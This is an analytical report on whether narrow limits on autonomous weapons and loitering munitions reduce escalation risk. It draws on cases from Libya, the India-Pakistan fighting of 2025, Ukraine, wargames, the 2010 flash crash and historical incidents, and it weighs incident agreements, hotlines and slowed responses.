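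Radar crews can escape munitions that home in on radar signals by switching off their radars. In 2020, Azerbaijan reportedly countered this by converting old Antonov An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sending them towards Armenian air defences. The crews turned on their radars to track the biplanes, and Harops dived on the signals.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a 7-kilogram Turkish quadcopter with a range of 10 kilometres, became famous in 2021 as the first autonomous weapon to hunt people. Its fame came from one paragraph in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. The panel wrote that, when the Turkish-backed Tripoli government defeated forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys.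 It added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The paragraph establishes less than the headlines suggested. The word "or" leaves open which weapon carried out which attack, and the drones included the Bayraktar TB-2, which people fly remotely. The panel described how the Kargu-2 was programmed but did not say that any particular one had selected a target by itself. A press report reposted by the AI Incident Database noted that the panel also did not say whether a Kargu-2 had killed or injured anyone.

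Theatrum Belli, a French military website, criticised the panel's methods. The panel had worked mostly from a distance because of the fighting and the pandemic, and had relied on testimony and social media. Theatrum Belli argued that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that they were fully autonomous.

The manufacturer, STM, denied the account. Its chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". But STM's earlier advertising described "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep-learning software. Bode and Watts found that references to autonomous attack disappeared from the company's material after the UN report, and they think STM changed the wording rather than the drone. STM's denial is therefore weak evidence about the drone's capability, but the company's material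 doesn't show that anyone used that capability in Libya.

The campaign group Article 36 cited the paragraph as a clear sign that technologies in urgent need of regulation were coming into use. The paragraph is clear enough evidence of capability, but it provides almost no evidence about escalation, because the panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had hit the wrong target, and the attacks it described took place during an offensive in a civil war.

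### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan is more relevant to escalation because both countries have nuclear weapons. *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig, 2026) reconstructs it from official statements, press reports, satellite images and photographs of debris. On 22 April 2025, militants killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and Pakistan denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck what it described as militant sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and apparently lost at least two fighter aircraft.

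Over the next two nights, Pakistan sent waves of drones into India. Ladwig cites one estimate of more than 300 in the first wave and about 600 in the second, many of them cheap decoys. On 8 May, India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars, describing its response as "in the same domain, with the same intensity". On 10 May, it struck Pakistani air bases with cruise missiles and other weapons, and Pakistan fired ballistic missiles. The two governments announced a ceasefire that evening.

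India probably used Israeli-made munitions against the radars, though it has not officially confirmed each weapon used. India did not name the weapon at the time, according to The War Zone's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* (2025). A later statement from India's Press Information Bureau credited loitering munitions with destroying radar and missile systems. Analysts judged that debris in Pakistan was consistent with Harpys or Harops. Those two weapons differ greatly in how much control a human has, so the debris doesn't show whether an operator approved each strike.

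The results are also disputed. Ladwig believes the strikes disabled some fixed radars and gave Indian aircraft more freedom in the final phase. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* calls the number of air-defence systems neutralised "almost negligible" compared with the number of drones launched. Dawn's *India's 'Israeli drone' gamble* quotes Pakistan's military spokesman as saying that one drone had "partially succeeded" near Lahore, injuring four soldiers.

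The danger was inadvertent escalation, even though nobody has shown that any of these munitions mistook its target. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, noted that armed forces traditionally reserve attacks on air defences for full-scale war. Quwa, a defence website, reported a claim from a purported Pakistani military source that some Harops had been recording radar signals to prepare a much larger offensive. Pakistan had also denied sending its own drones, so India's reply looked unprovoked to Pakistanis who believed the denial.

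That reading was partly right, since larger strikes followed within two days. Ladwig infers from the pattern of targets that India deliberately limited its attacks on radars and did not try to win control of the air. Pakistani commanders had to judge India's intentions during the fighting, with less information than Ladwig had.

This case shows a weakness in one of the best-supported narrow limits, the ICRC's limit to objects that are military by nature, which would allow attacks on air-defence radars. The rule protects civilians, but a munition that complies with it may still hit the equipment a nuclear-armed opponent most fears losing. A limit meant to prevent escalation would have to exclude some purely military targets, such as early-warning radars.

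Radar-hunting munitions can also affect a crisis without hitting anything. Ladwig suggests they encouraged Pakistani crews to keep their radars off. A crew with its radar off is safer, but it knows less about what is approaching and may have to guess.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine used AI in several types of drone before fully autonomous models appeared. In most of these, a pilot chooses the target and the software takes over for the last part of the flight, when jamming is most likely to cut the link. Pilots have also become prime targets, which gives both armies another reason to rely on fewer of them.

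In 2023, Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions they studied, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) described a long-range drone with a camera, a radio link and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run image-recognition software. Analysts thought the computer guided the drone onto its target at the end of its flight. The report, from a Ukrainian state-linked outlet, relied on photographs of the wreckage, which can show that a computer was on board but not which decisions it made.

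Less capable drones have also hit civilian buildings. In March 2022, a Russian KUB, which can reportedly attack only stationary targets, came down on a building in central Kyiv and set the roof on fire. Bode and Watts say KUBs found intact in the city had either malfunctioned or been brought down by Ukrainian jamming. A drone that goes off course and crashes can hit a building its sensors never selected, so better recognition software would not necessarily have helped.

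Ukraine has also tested software that selects its own targets. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the tests took place in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Nobody had reported deaths from the tests when that report came out in August.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it was supposed to choose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks.

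The evidence is much better than for Libya. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found drones with cameras but no antennas. They also recovered a Jetson Orin computer, whose model Nvidia confirmed from photographs. Its contents were not encrypted, so investigators could examine its stored terrain images and the code that showed which objects it had been trained to recognise.

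The findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, and no independent laboratory has published the code. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. The photographs that Nvidia checked came from two other drones, which had not exploded. Still, the drone that killed the three people probably worked in much the same way.

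The drone's target profile was about as narrow as possible, and its target recognition may not have failed. It never reached the propane tanks, and nobody has suggested that it mistook a person or a wall for a propane tank.

The drone's navigation failed. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the drone could not manoeuvre around a building near the petrol station. It had no antenna, so no pilot could intervene. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building, or might have seen people and turned away.

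People chose the targeting policy before launch. Ukrainian air-defence officials say Russia has used these tests to attack petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. With better software, the drone would have carried out that policy more reliably. If it had navigated perfectly, it would have blown up fuel tanks at a petrol station in a city, possibly killing more people.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The strike shows that limiting a system to a narrow category of targets does little good if people choose the wrong category. A rule that only required a short list of targets would have allowed propane tanks at a petrol station, but a rule limiting targets to military objects would have excluded them.

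### Low cost and the number of mistakes

A Jetson Orin computer costs a few hundred dollars. If a computer that cheap can replace a trained pilot, an army can launch many more drones, and the total number of mistakes may rise even if each drone makes fewer. Suppose a new drone cuts an army's error rate from 2% to 1% but is so cheap that the army carries out 3,000 engagements instead of 1,000. The army would then expect 30 mistaken attacks instead of 20. The error rate would have to fall to about 0.67% to keep the total at 20.

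More mistakes also raise the chance of at least one serious incident. If each mistake independently has a 5% chance of hitting something the opponent cares about, the chance of at least one such hit is 64% with 20 mistakes and 79% with 30.

The cheaper a weapon is, the more reason its makers also have to leave out safety features. Suppose a drone costs $1,000, and adding a radio and a second sensor for $500 would halve its error rate from 2% to 1%. With $1 million, an army could buy 1,000 basic drones, which would make 20 mistaken attacks, or 667 improved ones, which would make fewer than seven. But choosing the improved drones would mean a third fewer attacks overall. On a $100,000 missile, the same equipment would add only 0.5% to the price.

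These sums assume that the extra engagements don't replace other attacks. If drones replace artillery shells, their mistakes should be compared with the harm the shells would have done. Kramer reports that some experts want future weapons to carry AI because an unguided shell or bomb can't detect what it is about to hit. A drone that makes a mistake 1% of the time could be much better than shelling a town. In a standoff, though, nobody is firing shells yet, so any drone attack is additional.

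A weapon can be narrow without being cheap, though critics of narrow limits often treat the two as the same. The Harpy has a narrow task, but it is a large and sophisticated aircraft. The computer in the Molniya is a general-purpose product that Nvidia sells to students and start-ups, and it could also run software that recognises hundreds of kinds of object. Requiring simple recognition software would therefore hardly change the drone's price. Limiting how many drones an army launches would address the scale of their use directly, but such a limit would be much harder to agree on and to check.

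### Whether cheap weapons make force easier to choose

A government that sends a drone doesn't risk a pilot's death or capture. Some people therefore expect leaders to use force more often, while others argue that drones let a government respond without resorting to something worse.

The fighting in May 2025 partly supports both arguments. Pakistan could send hundreds of drones and deny it until the last night, which would have been much harder with crewed aircraft. Ladwig calls drones "a central escalatory dynamic" of the conflict, because they made it harder to tell spying, harassment and attack apart and left both sides less time to decide. On the other hand, India did not retaliate immediately for the aircraft it had just lost, and when it attacked the radars the next day, it did not have to risk more pilots. Pakistan acknowledged four wounded soldiers and some damage to a radar, and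 claimed that one civilian had died. Over the same period, mortars, tanks and missiles killed about 50 civilians along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir.

The limited-response argument is convincing about the damage from each strike but less so about the crisis as a whole, because the exchange of drones satisfied neither side and strikes on air bases followed. But nobody knows what India would have done without drones. It might have waited, or bombed the air bases two days earlier.

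Several low-risk raids can also carry more total risk than one high-risk raid. Suppose a crewed air raid has a 10% chance of provoking a major escalation, and a drone raid has a 2% chance. A government that carries out ten drone raids because they seem safe faces a total risk of about 18%, if the raids are independent. Five drone raids would carry slightly less risk than one crewed raid. Experiments that ask people how they would respond to a lost drone or a lost pilot give better evidence of the risk per raid than a single crisis can.

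None of this depends much on how narrow the weapon's capabilities are. Leaders find it easier to use drones because drones are cheap and carry no crew, which is just as true of drones with broad capabilities.

### Whether a mistaken identification has caused escalation

No publicly documented escalation has been traced to a loitering munition misidentifying its target. In Libya, the UN panel did not establish who or what chose the targets. In South Asia, the munitions apparently attacked the radars that India meant to hit. In Zaporizhzhia, the known failure was in navigation, and it happened during a full-scale war. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, governments disputed whether Russia had sent them deliberately, and nobody blamed target recognition.

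This is only weak reassurance, partly because the public might never learn of such a case. Investigators could explain the loss of the British Tornado in 2003 because the United States and Britain were allies and the battery's crew and equipment had survived. Enemies don't investigate together, and a munition that explodes destroys much of its own record. The side that launched it may call the strike deliberate rather than admit that it lost control, and the victim may assume that it was deliberate.

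Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that such an escalation has already happened, and a 10% chance that the public would have found out if it had. The lack of any known case should then lower that first estimate only to about 18%. If the public had a 90% chance of finding out, the estimate should fall to about 2%.

Loitering munitions have also had few opportunities to cause escalation by mistake. The 3/*n* rule for clean test records depends on the number of trials, and the relevant trials here are mistaken attacks during standoffs between states that could escalate. Nobody knows how many of those have occurred, and there may have been none. The thousands of strikes in Ukraine are weak evidence about this risk, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a major war and one more mistaken strike was unlikely to change it. The same strike on a quiet border could have very different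 consequences.

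## How an incident turns into a crisis

A mistaken strike becomes a crisis only if a person or an automated system responds to it. When both sides keep automated forces close to each other, the first response may come within seconds, before either government knows what has happened. Otherwise, leaders have to decide how to interpret the strike, usually knowing little about the weapon used.

### How simple rules combine

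Suppose two hostile countries face each other across a disputed strait. Country A flies unarmed patrol drones that turn towards any unfamiliar radar signal to locate it more precisely. It also keeps a few munitions in the air, which attack any radar that starts tracking one of those drones. Country B's coastal radars normally sweep the whole sky, but they start tracking any aircraft that turns towards them.

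Each rule is narrow and seems cautious, but together they start a fight. B's radar sweeps the sky, A's drone turns towards it, the radar starts tracking the drone, and A's munition destroys the radar. Every machine works as its designers intended, and none misidentifies anything.

Neither country could easily have found this in testing, because neither knows the other's rules. If each side's forces follow 20 rules, there are 160,000 possible sequences of four alternating moves (20 × 20 × 20 × 20). If A limits its forces to five rules, the number falls to 10,000. This makes testing easier, but A still has to guess B's 20 rules, and B can change them overnight.

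In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued that two opposing swarms of autonomous weapons would form one tightly coupled system, which nobody could test as a whole before a crisis. If the swarms were close together, a malfunction might start an exchange of fire, and so might a glint of sunlight that software mistook for a rocket's exhaust.

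Defense One (2015) described a similar loop between automatic cyber defences. One country's software traces an intrusion and attacks the network it came from, and the other country's software attacks back. As the volume of attacks grows, it passes preset limits, and the retaliation extends to new networks. People who stepped in would face a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would be better off if both stopped, but either would be exposed if it stopped alone.

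### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets are the usual comparison. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 600 points in five minutes and recovered most of that within the next 20.

In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators described an investment firm that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm's program followed a simple rule to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prices began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

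The selling program was extremely narrow. It followed its rule exactly, and the trouble came from how that rule interacted with everyone else's.

War is more dangerous than a market for two reasons. An exchange can pause trading for everyone, but nobody can pause a battle for all sides. The sinking of a ship also can't be undone, whereas the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the day's trades.

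Other differences between weapons and trading programs make a runaway exchange of fire less likely. Weapons take time to arrive, and they run out. Trading programs all react to the same prices, while a weapon reacts only to what its own sensors or network pick up. Shutting down weapons also stops the shooting, whereas prices fell further when alarmed trading firms shut down their programs, because there were fewer buyers.

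People disagree about the cause of the crash even with complete electronic records. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to it. Two governments trying to reconstruct a clash between drones would have much worse records and no common investigator.

### When an exchange grows and when it dies out

Whether an automated exchange grows depends on how many replies each attack triggers. Call the average number *r*. Then:

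*attacks in round n = initial attacks × r^n*

If *r* is 1.3, the tenth round of replies is about 14 times the size of the initial attack. If *r* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the exchange dies out. The table shows what happens after ten initial attacks.

| Average replies per attack | Attacks in the tenth round | Total after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | fewer than 1 | 33 |
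| 0.9 | 3 or 4 | 69 |
| 1.3 | 138 | 564 |

Suppose 13 opposing weapons can detect each attack, and each has a 10% chance of firing back once. Each attack then draws an average of 1.3 replies, so *r* is 1.3. If a stricter target profile lowers the chance to 7%, *r* falls to 0.91 and the exchange dies out, so a modest restriction can make a large difference. But if weapons are so cheap that the opponent has 26 in range instead of 13, *r* rises to 1.82 even with the stricter profile.

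An average above one reply per attack doesn't guarantee a runaway exchange, because the first few attacks may happen to draw no reply. If the number of replies to each attack follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.3, an exchange that starts with a single attack has a 58% chance of dying out by itself. If it starts with five attacks, the chance is only 6%. A fault that makes several identical weapons fire at once is therefore much more dangerous than one stray shot.

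The time between rounds matters as much as *r*. If each round takes ten seconds, ten rounds take less than two minutes. If each reply is a loitering munition that needs 20 minutes to reach its target, ten rounds take more than three hours, and by then somebody will probably have intervened.

Some narrow weapons can barely take part in such a loop. A Harpy reacts only to radar signals, so it doesn't fire back when attacked. Crews under attack also tend to switch their radars off, which lowers *r*. A weapon that answers any hostile act would be much more likely to keep an exchange going, even if it recognised its targets better.

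### Whether speed itself is dangerous

Fast weapons could make a crisis worse even if they never malfunction. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz examined the effects of autonomous weapons' faster operation and weaker human control. A government that expects to lose a war very quickly has a reason to strike first, or to authorise its weapons in advance to respond. Weaker human control can partly offset this risk, because commanders don't want weapons that might act against their wishes. Horowitz also pointed out that remotely piloted and autonomous weapons may differ only in software, so rivals can't easily tell which they face and may assume the worst.

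*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* extends the argument to nuclear weapons. If leaders fear that a fast conventional war could destroy their command system, they may plan to launch on warning or let local commanders decide whether to launch. Hurried people also rely more on snap judgements. But leaders usually want to keep control of escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work, so both have reasons to be careful. According to the article, countries are likely to take the greatest risks with AI if they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. If so, the governments whose restraint would matter most are the least likely to accept limits.

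Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation, and they know of no accidental war. This record is somewhat reassuring, but in most of those cases people had hours or days to work out what had happened. It is therefore better evidence of human patience than of what automated forces would do in the first two minutes of an incident.

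There is little direct evidence. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington research organisation CSIS, points out that claims about "flash wars" rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games. CSIS ran its own experiment in 2023 with 29 national security professionals. They played a country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, and each chose three responses from a list of 24. Only one of the two groups knew how far the rival had adopted AI. The groups' first responses did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of players in each group chose several kinds of pressure.

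This is weak evidence that AI is harmless in a crisis. If the groups were about equal in size, the test would more often than not have missed a real difference as large as 30% of players choosing some response in one group and 60% in the other. People also made every decision for their side, so the game did not test automated forces reacting to each other.

CSIS also argues that software is unlikely to mistake a surveillance flight for the start of a war, because wars are rare in the data it learns from. That may hold for a warning system that weighs probabilities, but it doesn't apply to a radar-homing munition, which doesn't estimate how likely war is.

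### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, explored these problems in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its wargame took place in a future East Asia where China, the United States and US allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article sets out the main moves:

1. Japan and the United States held exercises near disputed islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China merely watched.
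2. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of it, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
4. Japan and the United States sent submarine-hunting forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
5. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with people on board, the first deaths of the game.
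6. China fired missiles at both fleets, which withdrew after losing some people, and China declared victory.

RAND's researchers concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame. They also found that players changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. This could be a poor signal, because an opponent can't see a software setting unless somebody announces it.

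Japan and the United States mostly let humans decide and put machines at risk, while China relied more on machines to decide and had a crew aboard its submarine. The researchers judged China's combination more dangerous, because machines act before people can intervene and a crew's death creates pressure to retaliate. But being more cautious meant that the American and Japanese side kept reacting to China's moves.

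A single wargame can show how a crisis might develop but not how likely that course is, and different players might have stopped at the destroyer. The decisive steps in the Sasakawa outline also look more like the players' choices than the result of machines acting faster than the players could respond. China may have thought sinking an empty ship was low-risk, but the sinking led to the deaths on the submarine within two moves.

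### Losing a drone and losing a crew

The clearest experimental evidence concerns how governments respond when their aircraft are shot down. In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams, played American military planners during a crisis between two invented countries. In every game, a missile brought down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams heard that it was a Predator drone, and three heard that it was a crewed aircraft and all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

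None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. They also joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". In the games where a crew was lost, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off", and two teams planned to send forces across the border to recover the bodies.

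If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams had been going to strike anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly convincing, but its size is not. Four teams without a strike are still compatible with a true strike rate of up to 53% after losing a drone, and three strikes out of three are compatible with a rate as low as 37% after losing a crew. (Both figures use the same 5% standard as the 3/*n* rule.)

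Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US officers, who chose responses on a five-step scale from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

Actual events fit the pattern. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In 2019, Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million, and the United States replied with a cyberattack.

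But in another of his wargames, Lin-Greenberg found that people may be more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it is a drone. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports his wider conclusion that drones are likely to make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. However, The Forge, an Australian military website, cites a CNA report that argued, on largely conceptual grounds, that automated systems are likely to cause escalation. It also cites the researcher Jonathan Panter, who warned that serious errors may go unnoticed when machines take over human work.

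These findings support designing weapons without crews rather than limiting what the weapons can do. The Predator in the experiment was remotely piloted, and the players cared that nobody was on board, not how many things it could do. If a clash destroys only machines, leaders have more room to stop, but that advantage disappears as soon as an autonomous weapon kills somebody.

### When an AI weapon kills by mistake

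Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested a case closer to that one. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised the US president during a simulated confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly described the weapon as more or less accurate and its crew as well or poorly trained. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The researchers randomly chose whether China responded by trying to escalate or by trying to preserve the status quo.

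China's behaviour after the accident had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Each half of a comparison had only about 24 teams, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects. Still, the result may be awkward for supporters of narrow limits, who hope that commanders will use a weapon more cautiously if they know how unreliable it is, because these experts apparently did not.

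The players were also on the side that had made the mistake, so they knew it was a mistake, which the Chinese side of such a crisis would not know. Every team faced a misfire by an AI weapon, so Lamparth and colleagues couldn't show whether people respond differently to the same deaths when a human is at fault. No published experiment appears to have put players or survey respondents on the victim's side and compared their responses to AI and human mistakes.

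*The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2023) describes a survey experiment about an explosion that might have been a Russian attack or an accident. Some respondents learned that Russia had claimed responsibility and others that it had denied it. Denial did not seem to change how many supported escalation, such as an American airstrike on a Russian base in Ukraine. This is only a hint about how people would react if a state admitted a strike and called it a mistake, since an admission at least gives the victim somebody to hold to account.

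### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, got no reply to their radio warnings, and fired two missiles at it about seven minutes after it took off.

The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, although the Stanley Center lists the shootdown among mistakes that show the risks of automation. The US Navy's investigation found that crew members under stress had misread or misreported the data, partly because they already expected an attack. The ship's display made these errors easier to make.

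Within hours of the accident, the Pentagon announced that the aircraft had been descending at high speed outside the commercial air corridor. The ship's recordings later showed that it had been climbing inside the corridor. Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate, and the false first account can only have made it harder to believe that the attack was an honest mistake.

Yet Iran did not respond with a major attack. About two weeks later, it accepted a UN ceasefire in its long war with Iraq. Some historians think its leaders took the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war fully. If so, this misreading helped end the war because Iran was exhausted and had no good way to fight back. A stronger country that suspected the same thing might have attacked instead. The United States expressed regret. In 1996 it agreed to pay $131.8 million to settle Iran's court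 case, including $61.8 million for the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

### Russian drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, about 20 drones crossed into Poland. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot several down, and Poland temporarily closed airports, including Warsaw's main one. Nobody died. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap decoys made mostly of foam and plywood.

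Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said the drones had gone off course because of electronic jamming. President Trump suggested that the incursion could have been a mistake. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not.

The number of drones is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because jamming can mislead many identical drones at once, just as one software fault can make identical weapons fail together. Many people took the number as proof of intent, reasoning that one drone might stray but surely not 20. That reasoning is sound if drones go astray independently. If each has a 1% chance of straying for its own reasons, a raid would need about 2,000 drones to produce 20 strays on average. The drones' programmed routes would be much better evidence, if investigators could recover them from the wreckage.

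Poland's response was firm but limited. It requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which allies can use when they feel threatened, and NATO sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern flank. Poland could do this without deciding whether the incursion was deliberate, because better air defence helps against both stray and hostile drones. If 20 people had died, Tusk would have found it much harder to choose a response that suited both an accident and an attack.

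### Whether an accident is easier to believe or easier to fake

A government that has made a mistake will normally say so if the alternative is war. A government that attacked on purpose may say exactly the same thing. Suppose the victim initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a strike was accidental. If every government that made a mistake would call it one, and 80% of deliberate attackers would use the same excuse, then hearing the claim raises the chance of an accident only to 56%:

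*0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56*

Evidence helps more if an honest government can produce it and a dishonest one can't. Suppose technical records showing that an incident was accidental are available after 60% of real accidents, but an attacker could fake them convincingly only 10% of the time. If the victim initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the incident was an accident, seeing such records should raise that estimate to 86%.

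Narrow weapons have an advantage after a mistaken attack because the error can be easier to explain and verify. If a munition homes in on a neutral frigate, its owner can say which radar signal it was programmed to detect. The frigate's navy can then check whether its own radar transmits a similar signal, without having to trust the owner. Investigators may also be able to recover the munition's signal library from the wreckage. If a neural network identified the target, the owner might know only that the confidence score exceeded the threshold. If a general-purpose model chose the target by weighing many kinds of information, there might be no explanation that an outsider could check.

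But the same predictability can help a commander disguise a deliberate attack as an accident. If a munition is known to mistake one radar for another, a commander who wants to hit the neutral frigate can launch it nearby and blame the fault. Genuine records would then support a false story, and the victim would have to investigate why the commander launched the munition there.

A predictable fault also weakens the excuse that an incident was an accident, even when the excuse is true. An owner who knew about the fault and launched anyway was at least reckless, and the victim may see little difference between recklessness and malice. A second identical "accident" would be even harder to believe, because the owner had a chance to fix the fault after the first.

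A narrow weapon makes it easier to check how a strike happened, but not why someone launched it. Outsiders can check how it happened only if the weapon's owner releases information quickly, which armed forces dislike doing. If the owner publishes the signal library, enemies can also learn which signals to avoid and which to imitate.

### Agreements on incidents

By 1972, the American and Soviet navies had been shadowing each other for years, so closely that their ships sometimes collided. That year's Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and signal what they were doing, and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies then met every year to review the latest incidents.

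*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model, as a forum for sharing information about deployed military systems that use machine learning. The agreement would be more useful if it covered all autonomous weapons, because a munition that compares radar signals with a stored list needs no machine learning but could still cause the kind of incident the agreement is meant to handle.

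Breaking Defense reports that participants in a wargame run by two American research organisations, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, thought Washington should lead on safety rules for uncrewed vehicles in the Pacific even if China doesn't agree to them. A country that publishes how its drones will behave at least makes them easier to interpret. It also tells an opponent how close it can come before the drones react.

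The 1972 agreement worked partly because captains could see each other, talk by radio and use judgement. A drone can't do this unless somebody has programmed it to. Engineers could program it to stay five kilometres from any warship, but they couldn't simply program it to avoid threatening behaviour.

### Hotlines and markings

Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A hotline is cheap and requires no agreement about weapons, but it helps only if both sides use it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly admit the mistake for two days, although the two armies had a hotline. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

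The owner of an autonomous weapon may not know what to say after a strike, because a munition without a radio can't send back data on what it has hit. The victim may learn of the strike first. An owner who rushes out an explanation may repeat the Pentagon's mistake of 1988. It might be better at first to admit owning the weapon, promise to share the records and announce that other weapons of the same type have been grounded. Grounding them deprives the owner of their use, so it is more convincing than an apology.

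Lights, paint or radio signals could show that a vehicle has no crew, or that it is on patrol rather than attacking. This might encourage the kind of restraint that Lin-Greenberg observed, since leaders who know they have lost only a machine can respond mildly. But armed forces won't want to make their drones easier to find, and an attacker could put a patrol marking on an armed drone. Markings also can't prove what a drone's software will do.

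### Slower responses

The most direct remedy for automated exchanges of fire is to slow them down. A government could require human approval for any return fire in peacetime, or program its weapons to pause after each engagement, much as the futures exchange paused trading in 2010. Either rule would lengthen the time between rounds. Limiting each weapon to one reply an hour would also reduce *r*.

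The danger of a delay depends on the threat. An anti-ship missile that appears 25 kilometres away and travels at 300 metres per second leaves 83 seconds to respond, so a one-minute wait could be fatal. A propeller-driven munition travelling at 50 metres per second leaves more than eight minutes over the same distance. A single rule for every weapon would therefore be either too slow for missile defence or faster than necessary for everything else. Offensive weapons can nearly always wait, because a loitering munition can circle for another five minutes without anyone dying as a result.

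Governments will doubt whether their rivals are waiting too. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. For example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement would show whether a drone will pause for 60 seconds before it fires back, and an engineer could remove the pause with a software update. A country might still adopt the rule alone if it fears a runaway exchange more than the loss of a few drones. Lin-Greenberg's teams suggest that military planners can accept such a loss.

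## General-purpose AI in targeting and crisis advice

Armed forces now use general-purpose models for part of the work done by the human planners in Lin-Greenberg's wargames. They process intelligence, help find targets and suggest options to commanders. A strict narrow-capability rule would keep these models out of weapons, so the case for it depends partly on how they behave when the stakes are high.

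Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). But a model can still influence such a decision by shaping the assessments and options that reach the person in charge.

### Language models as national leaders

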